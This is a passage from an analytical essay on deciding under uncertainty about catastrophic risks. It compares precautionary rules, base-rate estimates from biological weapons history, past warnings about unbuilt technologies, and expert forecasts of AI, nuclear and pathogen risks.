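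Maximin is much less useful for dividing a budget. In the last section's invented example, the worst outcome was 100 million deaths under biological defence and 60 million under either prevention or general resilience. Maximin rules out biological defence but ranks the other two equally. If both dangers could kill everyone, it would rank every possible budget equally. Money usually makes a catastrophe less likely without making it impossible, so extinction would remain the worst outcome however the money was divided.

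The rule works best where a decision removes the worst outcome completely. A laboratory can eliminate the risk from its own experiments by not making mirror bacteria. A government can come close to eliminating the risk from mirror bacteria, but someone else might still make them. It can't come close with biological weapons, because the means to make them already exist. An official deciding how much to spend on enforcing a ban therefore has to ask how much the ban reduces the probability of catastrophe.

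### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. The same reasoning can let very unlikely disasters dominate a budget. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth in the future, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all has an expected loss of 10,000 lives. A 0.3% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people has an expected loss of 300. An official who ranks dangers by expected loss would spend money on preventing the one-in-a-trillion disaster first, and someone could always invent another scenario with a larger loss.

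Maximin has the same weakness, because it counts a one-in-a-trillion danger exactly as much as a 10% one.

The traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there may be other gods, who punish people for believing in the wrong one. A similar objection applies to precautions against extremely unlikely catastrophes. If an official may ban a technology on a one-in-a-trillion chance that the ban prevents extinction, she also has to consider a one-in-a-trillion chance that the ban causes it, perhaps by stopping research that would have led to a cure for a later plague. With chances this small, she has no way to tell which is bigger.

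Zhu similarly objects that if a possibility as distant as mirror life justifies halting basic research, then "all sorts of other dangers" in biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science would justify precautionary regulation too. Past alarms give him some support. Charo told the National Academies workshop that the US government's 2016 threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments called it a technology to watch, and eventually they stopped mentioning it.

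In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the rule by keeping Rawls's conditions and adding that the outcomes must be realistic. Mirror bacteria probably meet this requirement. Biologists can describe how the harm would happen, and specialists in several fields have tried to find a flaw in the account. Pascal's problem arises only if the chance of catastrophe from a released mirror bacterium is about one in a trillion, and nobody has shown that it is that small.

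But asking whether a danger is realistic means asking whether it is likely enough to worry about, and people can disagree about that too. Ellington told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of things that might harm humanity, although he thinks it is worth studying. He also said that so much is unknown that risk assessment is very difficult, so it is hard to see how he could be confident in ranking it that low.

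### The one per cent doctrine

Precautions can do great harm when people ignore the probability of the danger. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as though it were certain.

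This differs slightly from maximin, since a danger has to reach 1% before it counts. Any danger at or above that level gets the response that would suit a certain one. Suskind argues that the same thinking helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003. The public case for the war included the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, which turned out not to exist. Well over 100,000 people died in the war and the violence that followed.

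Cheney's rule also contradicts itself. In 2003 there was clearly at least a 1% chance that an invasion would go disastrously wrong. If the government had to treat that as certain too, the rule would have required it both to invade and not to invade. The rule seems to give clear guidance only when people apply it to the enemy's actions and forget to apply it to their own.

Kalra and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for mirror life, although they think it could do more harm than earlier pandemics and wars. They want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They also advise great caution about any action or statement that could start a competition. A government that treated a 1% suspicion as a certainty might begin its own secret programme and help create the organism it feared.

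An overly broad research ban would also create risks. The British experts said stopping all research on mirror life would weaken the country's ability to manage the risks. Zhu thinks work on mirror molecules could produce enzymes that detect and destroy mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues partly agree, since they support open research into detection and the immune response as long as nobody makes the bacteria or their key precursors.

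### What people give up

The rule is easiest to defend when following it costs very little. Let $B$ be the benefit that people lose through a ban, $L$ the loss in a catastrophe, and $p$ the amount by which the ban reduces the probability of that catastrophe. The ban is worthwhile on average if

$$p > \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that mirror bacteria would help make drugs that saved 10,000 lives, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The ban would then be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 800,000. An official doesn't need a good estimate to decide whether the ban meets that threshold. She only has to think the danger is not extremely far-fetched, which is why the scientists' rule doesn't require a probability.

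The benefits of making mirror bacteria seem small. WHO says that there are few beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and that advances in chemical synthesis could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* goes too far in saying that mirror life "offers no practical benefit". The British experts noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities, which is a main reason for wanting mirror organisms.

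A ban also gives up more if governments draw the line earlier. Adamala would draw it at the mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build a mirror ribosome because it would probably speed up the search for new drugs. Even Ellington suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Banning it could be the right choice, but researchers are already working towards it, so supporters of that ban need a better estimate of the danger than supporters of a ban on mirror bacteria do.

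AI is a much harder case than mirror life. People already use it for programming, medicine and scientific research, and the general abilities that make it useful for this work could also make it dangerous. Ellington compared the warning about mirror life to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime" thirty years later. The comparison fits AI quite well but fits mirror bacteria poorly, because they have few uses.

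Suppose that a ten-year pause in AI development delayed medical advances that would have saved 50 million lives. This figure is invented too, but it is less than a tenth of the people who will die in ten years at current rates. If a catastrophe would cause the same eight billion deaths, the pause would have to reduce the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points to save lives on balance. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the original risk would have to be above 6%. The official still needs a probability to decide, because Ord's 10% estimate for AI would justify the pause in both cases and Fodor's 0.05% would not justify it in either.

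If a catastrophe would also prevent the lives of Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future people, the pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 200 million. Almost any suspicion of danger would then justify a pause, which brings back the problem with Pascal's wager.

A narrower rule would give up fewer benefits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The ban would leave most current uses of AI alone. Like the rule for mirror bacteria, it gives no probability and requires evidence of safety before development goes ahead. But it would be harder to apply, because AI researchers have no agreed test for when a system is approaching superintelligence,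 whereas a chemist can check whether a cell's proteins are left-handed or right-handed. A cautious government would have to stop some way short of where it thought the line was, and would lose more of the benefits the earlier it stopped.

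## What past events say about biological weapons and about unbuilt technologies

An official estimating a probability will usually start with past events. For biological weapons, she can look at a century of programmes, attacks and accidents. Mirror bacteria and AI beyond human control have no such record, so she would have to count something else, such as how often earlier warnings about unbuilt technologies came true.

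### A century of biological weapons

States have caused most of the deaths from biological weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists eleven countries that ran offensive biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, starting with Germany in 1915. The Soviet programme ran from 1920 to 1992, continuing for 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to possess such weapons, came into force in 1975.

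These countries rarely used the biological weapons they made. The histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on contain 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the convention. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War were the worst. They caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The records are poor, and some historians put the campaign's total in the hundreds of thousands.

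Death tolls from biological weapons have been much smaller since 1945. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to cause human extinction, tried several times to attack people with biological agents and killed nobody. It then used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific found 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, and only the letters had killed anyone.

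Since 1945, the people who most wanted to cause mass death have lacked the ability, and the governments that came closest to having it have held back. Anyone who bases a forecast on this history assumes that both will stay true.

### Turning no events into a yearly rate

As far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately killed more than 100,000 people with a biological weapon in the 81 years since 1945. Dividing zero by 81 gives a rate of zero, which would mean that such an attack is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a more sensible answer in the eighteenth century. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone thinks every yearly rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The chance of getting through $n$ years without an attack is $(1-p)^n$, so high rates become less plausible with each quiet year. The average rate, weighted by how well each one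 fits the record, is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

For 81 years this comes to 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. If $k$ of $n$ years had contained an attack, the estimate would be $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

Laplace's starting assumption is strange for a catastrophe. Few people in 1945 would have thought a yearly rate between 80% and 90% as plausible as one between 0% and 10%. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed an alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. It leads to

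$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{n+1}$$

which is about 0.6% a year. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a formula from the literature on failures that have never occurred, $1/(3n)$, and that gives 0.4%. Someone who started by treating every tenfold range of rates, from 1 in 100,000 up to certainty, as equally plausible would end up at about 0.2%.

So four people who agree about the history can still give estimates that differ by a factor of six, because they started from different assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic of this size at 0.3% a year, which is within the range of those four estimates.

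Another calculation needs no starting assumption. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of 81 quiet years would be $(1-r)^{81}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 3.6%. An official can therefore be fairly confident that the average rate over the period was below 3.6% a year. The record sets no lower limit, because 81 quiet years are also what she would expect if the rate were one in a million. It also tells her little about the rates in between. The chance of 81 quiet years is 38% at a rate of 1.2% and 78% at a rate of 0.3%, so the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one.

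### What to count

The official also has to decide which years and events to include. The table shows how the estimates change with these choices, using a threshold of 100,000 deaths throughout.

| What she counts | Years | Events | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks since 1945 | 81 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Deliberate attacks since the convention came into force in 1975 | 51 | 0 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
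| Deliberate attacks since 1915, with each Japanese attack separate | 111 | 0 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| The same, with Japan's whole campaign as one event above the threshold | 111 | 1 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Attacks and accidents since 1945, including the 1977 influenza | 81 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| The same, including COVID-19 | 81 | 2 | 3.6% | 3.0% | 7.6% |

Starting in 1945 leaves out Japan's attacks, the one campaign that might have passed the threshold. There is a reasonable case for excluding them, since they were part of a world war between great powers. But such a war is also one of the most likely settings for a future attack, so anyone who excludes them is estimating the risk in peacetime and should say so.

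Including accidents changes the estimate even more. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back almost unchanged and killed an estimated 700,000 people. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If it did, and if COVID-19 also came from a laboratory, the estimate under Laplace's rule triples. The estimated yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic therefore depends heavily on two outbreaks whose origins nobody has established. An official comparing weapons with unbuilt technologies can leave accidents out, but should then leave them out for both. That would remove much of the case against mirror bacteria, since many people fear an accidental release.

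All the figures in the table also assume that the rate has stayed the same. Baum objects to the same assumption in a common argument about natural disasters. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which under his formula implies that the yearly chance of a natural disaster wiping it out is only about two in a million. He replies that the fact that early humans survived shows little about whether modern civilisation would survive the same eruption or pandemic.

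The objection applies even more strongly to biological weapons, because both the tools and the people who might use them have changed. For much of the period, great powers ran large programmes with methods that biologists would now find primitive. Most of those programmes have ended, while far more people now have the skills. If the official decides that only the last ten years resemble the years to come, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or 8.3% a year, about seven times her first estimate. The figure rises because she has excluded 71 quiet years, even though nothing has happened to make an attack seem more likely.

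### From five deaths to five billion

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that it ignores the size of the attack. No biological attack since 1945 is known to have killed 1,000 people, let alone a billion, so the rule gives attacks of either size a 1.2% chance per year. They can't be equally likely, because any attack that kills a billion people also kills a thousand, and most attacks that kill a thousand would kill far fewer than a billion.

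Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated how likely biological attacks of different sizes are. They divided 18 cases by 85 years, which gives about 20% a year for any biological warfare, and halved it because many of the cases happened during great-power wars. They estimated a 1% chance per year of attacks that kill thousands to tens of thousands of people. That size range is based partly on 17,000 infections in an epidemic, which they list beside 30,000 deaths in China without distinguishing infections from deaths. Even so, if 1% is roughly right for attacks of that size, 1.2% is too high for attacks that kill more than 100,000.

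There are no past cases of human extinction, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models to estimate the risk. The first takes its range from the 2008 survey in Oxford. The top of the range is the survey's 2% figure for engineered pandemics, and the bottom is its 0.05% figure for natural pandemics, which isn't an estimate about weapons.

The second model starts from research that makes dangerous pathogens. Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four for research in other countries. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

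The third model extends the pattern in past death tolls. In earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks became about three times rarer each time the number of deaths rose tenfold. Researchers call this a power law, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie write it as

$$P(\text{more than } x \text{ deaths}) = x^{-0.5}$$

The chance that an attack kills five billion people comes to about 1 in 70,000. To estimate the yearly risk of extinction, they assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars, using 97 wars between 1820 and 1997.

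| Model | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million |

The highest estimate is about 12,500 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from the last step in each model, the chance that a terrible pandemic would end humanity, which is based on someone's judgement. Although these figures start from real accidents and attacks, they are therefore no more empirical than the estimates for unbuilt technologies.

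With one attack a year, the power law gives a figure of about 0.3% for 100,000 deaths, which matches the experts' figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because the formula fits the recent record badly. It assumes that every attack kills at least one person, and it implies that about 13 of the 42 incidents in Gryphon's assessment should have killed ten or more. Only one of the 42 killed anybody, and it killed fewer than ten. If the official applies the formula only to attacks that kill, the 0.3% falls to less than 0.01%.

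Millett and Snyder-Beattie focused more on how to spend money than on the probabilities. They supposed that spending $250 billion on better health systems over a century would cut deaths from ordinary attacks by 20% and the risk of extinction by 1%. Preventing extinction would then cost between about 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved, while preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands would cost at least $250,000 per year of life saved. The estimates for extinction differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, but the ranking is the same across the whole range, which suggests that an official can sometimes rank risks without good probabilities.

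But the ranking holds mainly because the analysis counts $10^{16}$ years of life that future people would lose, and records of past attacks can't settle how much those years should count. With the future discounted by 5% a year, the second model gave a cost of $330,000 to $16 million, too high to compete with ordinary health care.

### Zero years of experience

Nobody has ever made a mirror bacterium, so for a catastrophe caused by one, both $n$ and $k$ are zero. Laplace's rule and Jeffreys's both give 1/2. Baum's formula requires dividing by zero, and the upper limit is 100%.

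With no years of data, Laplace's rule gives one half because that is the average of all the rates between 0 and 1, which he assumed were equally plausible before he looked at any evidence. The answer therefore reflects only that assumption. The same assumption implies a 91% chance of at least one catastrophe in the first ten years, which is absurd as a forecast.

A year without a catastrophe counts as evidence about the risk only if the catastrophe could have happened that year. The official therefore can't use the 81 years since 1945 to estimate the risk from mirror bacteria, which did not exist in any of them. Doing so would give 1.2% a year, the same as for a biological attack, and would give that same figure for any other technology that has not been built.

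She does have a few years of data for estimating whether somebody will build the technology. Scientists picked out mirror bacteria as a research project in 2019, and the rule turns seven years without success into a probability of 1/9, or 11%, a year. This estimate is also poor, because the rule leaves out what chemists know about which parts of a mirror cell they can and can't make.

Past events can become a poor guide to an existing risk if the technology behind it changes fast enough, so biological weapons differ less from mirror bacteria in this respect than they seem to. The estimated risk depends on how many past years resemble the years ahead. Someone who thinks biology has changed little since 1945 can count 81 years, while someone who thinks AI models transformed the danger two years ago can count only two, which gives a risk of 25% a year under Laplace's rule. As the number of years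 falls, the estimate rises towards one half and depends less on evidence.

### Germ warfare in 1924

To better judge the risk from an unbuilt technology, the official needs a different reference class. She could use earlier warnings about technologies that nobody had yet made to work. If most of those warnings came true, she has a reason to take the next one seriously.

In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped found the League of Nations, told colleagues there that scientists might one day develop "bacteriological attack". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, says this was the first reference to germ warfare in the League's public records. The following year Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia reported to the League's Assembly that chemical and bacteriological weapons might "threaten the very existence of mankind and civilisation".

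A League of Nations committee asked chemists and bacteriologists for their opinions, and all four bacteriologists replied. They struggled to see how germs would be useful to an army, because nobody could control how far an epidemic spread, and it might cross borders and continue after the war ended. They also doubted that germs would survive most of the ways an army might deliver them. The committee concluded in 1924 that such weapons could not paralyse an enemy's defences, but added that scientific progress might yet make them formidable and that somebody should monitor developments.

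The League never officially released the report, but the press got hold of its contents. Time's *Horrible Prospects* called the report "well calculated to arouse the fears" of Europe. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germs in war. It did not stop anyone from making them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

The experts' forecast was fairly accurate. Within twenty years Japan had killed tens of thousands of people with germs, and germs had not decided any war. The experts knew less about their own time. They reported that nobody had used germs in the First World War, but Germany had used them against animals. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's dates, the Soviet Union and France both had biological weapons programmes while the committee was working. The experts thought the technology was more hypothetical than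 it was because its developers kept it secret. An official who sorts today's technologies into built and unbuilt could also mistake a secret technology for an unbuilt one.

Beneš's forecast is harder to score because it had no date. In the hundred years since he made it, germ warfare has not threatened the existence of mankind. Whether the League's warning came true depends on whether one judges it by what he said or by what the bacteriologists said.

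### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that the first explosion might destroy the world. If it made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, might fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere.

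The reaction spreads only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it, and hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. Three physicists wrote up the calculation of these two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately made worst-case assumptions, such as that the nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed. Even under these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than fusion released it at every temperature. The margin became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb much larger than any then planned could reach them, and a fireball that big would lose more energy through a further effect.

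The report is dated a year after the first test, and it isn't clear how closely it follows the wartime reasoning. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew before the test that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Edward Teller, one of the report's three authors, was a little less sure. He wrote to a colleague in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the July test had required extrapolating further from what they knew. He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for saying this. The report concludes that the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommends more work.

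Countries have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests without igniting the air or the oceans. In 1979 two other physicists showed that neither could sustain the reaction. The oceans could sustain it only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

This was a false alarm, and physicists could show this because the feared process was purely physical. They could put an upper limit on every uncertain quantity and check whether the conclusion still held, much as others later did for particle colliders. Nobody can do that yet for an AI beyond human control. Mirror bacteria fall in between, since biologists can measure some of the relevant quantities but not others.

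In 1939, when the atomic bomb was still an unbuilt technology, physicists warned governments that someone might make one. They were right, and in 1945 two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The history of the bomb therefore includes a correct warning as well as a mistaken one.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They mostly used a relative of a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape a laboratory and spread between people.

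In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to pause the recombinant DNA experiments that worried them most. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that there were few data on it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, including the use of bacterial strains that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

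Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease also argued that the usual laboratory strain was too weak to cause an epidemic. The institutes relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s scientists could do most of the experiments with few special precautions. Nobody has shown that any of these experiments caused an epidemic.

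The danger of an accidental epidemic was probably small from the beginning, although the scientists could not have known that in 1974. The safeguards could explain why there was no disaster in the first few years, but not why there was none after the rules were gone and thousands of laboratories had taken up the technique.

The organisers at Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that its scientists developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. As with the atomic bomb, whether the alarm was false depends on the danger. The people who worried about accidents seem to have been wrong, but some of those who worried about weapons, and were not invited to discuss them, had good reason to worry.

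### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Three cases are very few, and researchers have tried to collect more. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases in which critics said a government had regulated a danger that wasn't real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist.

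Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, found that only four of the 88 supposed false alarms really were false alarms. The four were the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still unclear. In most of the remaining cases, no government had acted, or the regulation had exchanged one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms, but they accept that false alarms can do harm, since the measures against swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths.

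Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study counted many very uncertain dangers as real, sometimes by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement. He argued that such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. The rule about evidence also lowers the count of false alarms, because a danger that doesn't exist isn't listed as one until scientists are confident that it doesn't exist, which can take decades.

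The study doesn't give a rate of false alarms. If about 29 of the 88 cases were real dangers and four were false alarms, then 12% of the settled cases were false. If every unclear case also proved false, the share would be 53%. Both figures cover only alarms that somebody had already called false, so they leave out dangers such as asbestos, which hardly anyone now disputes.

The list is also not much help with unbuilt technologies. Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease all existed, and scientists could test them, when governments acted against them. The fear of igniting the atmosphere would not count as a false alarm under the study's definition, because no government restricted anything in response.

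### Why the warnings cannot be counted

The official could still estimate the chance that the next warning will come true by counting past ones. If none of the three historical warnings came true, Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. If she decides that Japan's attacks proved the League's experts right, it gives 40%. If she also counts the warning about the atomic bomb, two of four warnings were true and the rule gives 50%, the same as with no evidence. Even three clear false alarms would be compatible with a 63% chance that the next warning is true. She would need about 300 false alarms in a row to be 95% sure that the chance was below 1%.

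Finding more stories of the same kind would not fix this. People remember the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere because the idea is so dramatic, and they remember the Asilomar conference because scientists still argue about whether to repeat it. Nobody has kept a list of the quiet warnings that people forgot, whether or not they came true. A fair count would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. The 2008 Oxford survey is a small list of this kind, but nobody can finish scoring it until 2100.

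Any list of past warnings about human extinction is also biased, and searching for more cases cannot fix this. If the first atomic test had set fire to the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to record it. The list can therefore contain only false alarms and unresolved warnings, however dangerous the world has been. Beard and colleagues call this effect an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. It matters much less for a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, because many survivors could record it.

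Warnings also change what people do. They are usually meant to make the harm less likely, as the moratorium of 1974 and the Geneva Protocol were, but they can also interest people in the thing they warn against. By several historians' accounts, Shiro Ishii, who led Japan's germ warfare programme, took the Protocol's ban as a sign that the weapons must be worth having. When SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, prepared a large study of chemical and biological weapons around 1970, it considered whether publishing the study would help the weapons to spread. It decided that governments find such things out for themselves and that secrecy mostly keeps the public ignorant.

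Because of this, even a complete list would not measure the chance of harm if nobody acts, which is what the official wants to know. It would record what happened after people had reacted. Suppose governments ban mirror bacteria because of the 2024 warning and nobody ever makes them. A historian counting cases in 2060 might record that warning as a false alarm, and she would have no way to check, because the ban prevented the experiment that could prove her wrong.

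## Whether expert forecasts about unbuilt technologies carry information

When there are no past cases to count, an official can ask people who have studied the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked about AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens using the same thresholds and dates, so the answers allow a fairer comparison between unbuilt and existing technologies than most published estimates do.

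### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others studied existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk*, warns against treating the biology specialists as typical of their field. She suspects that they worry more than most. According to a reader's comment under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which quotes the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the effective altruism movement work on preventing human extinction.

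Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams that contained only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could try to persuade each other. In the last stage, each team also saw another team's arguments.

Most forecasting tournaments pay people whose forecasts turn out to be right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this works badly for existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow. Nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, and survival is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. For example, forecasts of a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 imply survival chances of 97% and 99.62%. If humanity survives, that outcome favours the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03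 (0.9962/0.97).

The organisers therefore paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast well. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The best predictions of those answers scored highest. The method assumes that someone who understands the evidence will also know how other informed people are likely to read it.

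The people who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of the risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters was 0.088%. Among AI specialists, the median fell from 3% to 0.24%, although the top fifth contained only five people. The lower estimates are not necessarily better. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so the scores may partly measure how well they know each other.

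### Eightfold and hundredfold disagreements

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. The specialist figure for each danger comes from people who specialise in it.

| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
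|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from all causes combined. The median expert gave 20% and 6%.

The specialists' estimate for extinction by AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this kind of disagreement as evidence that governments shouldn't use such forecasts, but the two groups also disagree about existing risks. The specialists' estimate is about seven times as high for extinction by nuclear war and a hundred times as high for extinction by engineered pathogens, the widest gap in the table.

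The groups were much closer on catastrophes. They differed by a factor of about six for AI, four for engineered pathogens and two for nuclear war, and they almost agreed about natural pathogens. Astral Codex Ten points out that both groups gave similar and reasonable answers wherever there was clear past data, as there is for natural epidemics. There is some past data for nuclear war too, but only on much smaller harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that its forecasters could not agree whether to count zero, one or two relevant events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change an estimate tenfold or more. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. This disagreement matters most for extinction, because people in remote places would probably survive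 the explosions.

For AI, the extinction figure is about 18% of the catastrophe figure among superforecasters and 25% among specialists, so the two groups are fairly close. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1% among superforecasters and 33% among specialists. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore comes from differing estimates of how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction, as it did in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models. The 33% is based on seven people's answers.

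A median forecast can conceal odd individual answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* reports that seven of 163 participants put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear war. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so these participants either rounded down or didn't mean it.

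### What the two groups agreed on

People who disagree about how large the risks are may still agree about which is larger, and the order may be enough to divide a budget. In this tournament, both groups rated the unbuilt technology, AI, as a greater risk than the existing one, engineered pathogens, for both catastrophe and extinction.

Both groups also rated engineered pathogens the least likely of the three man-made risks to cause a catastrophe, below nuclear war. Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk lowest for extinction too. Her figures don't quite support this, because the biology specialists' estimate of 1% for engineered pathogens is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for nuclear war.

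The specialists and superforecasters disagreed about which risk ranks first. The specialists put AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Their curves for the two risks cross, as Kaplan and Garrick described, so even the superforecasters' own forecasts don't give a single ranking.

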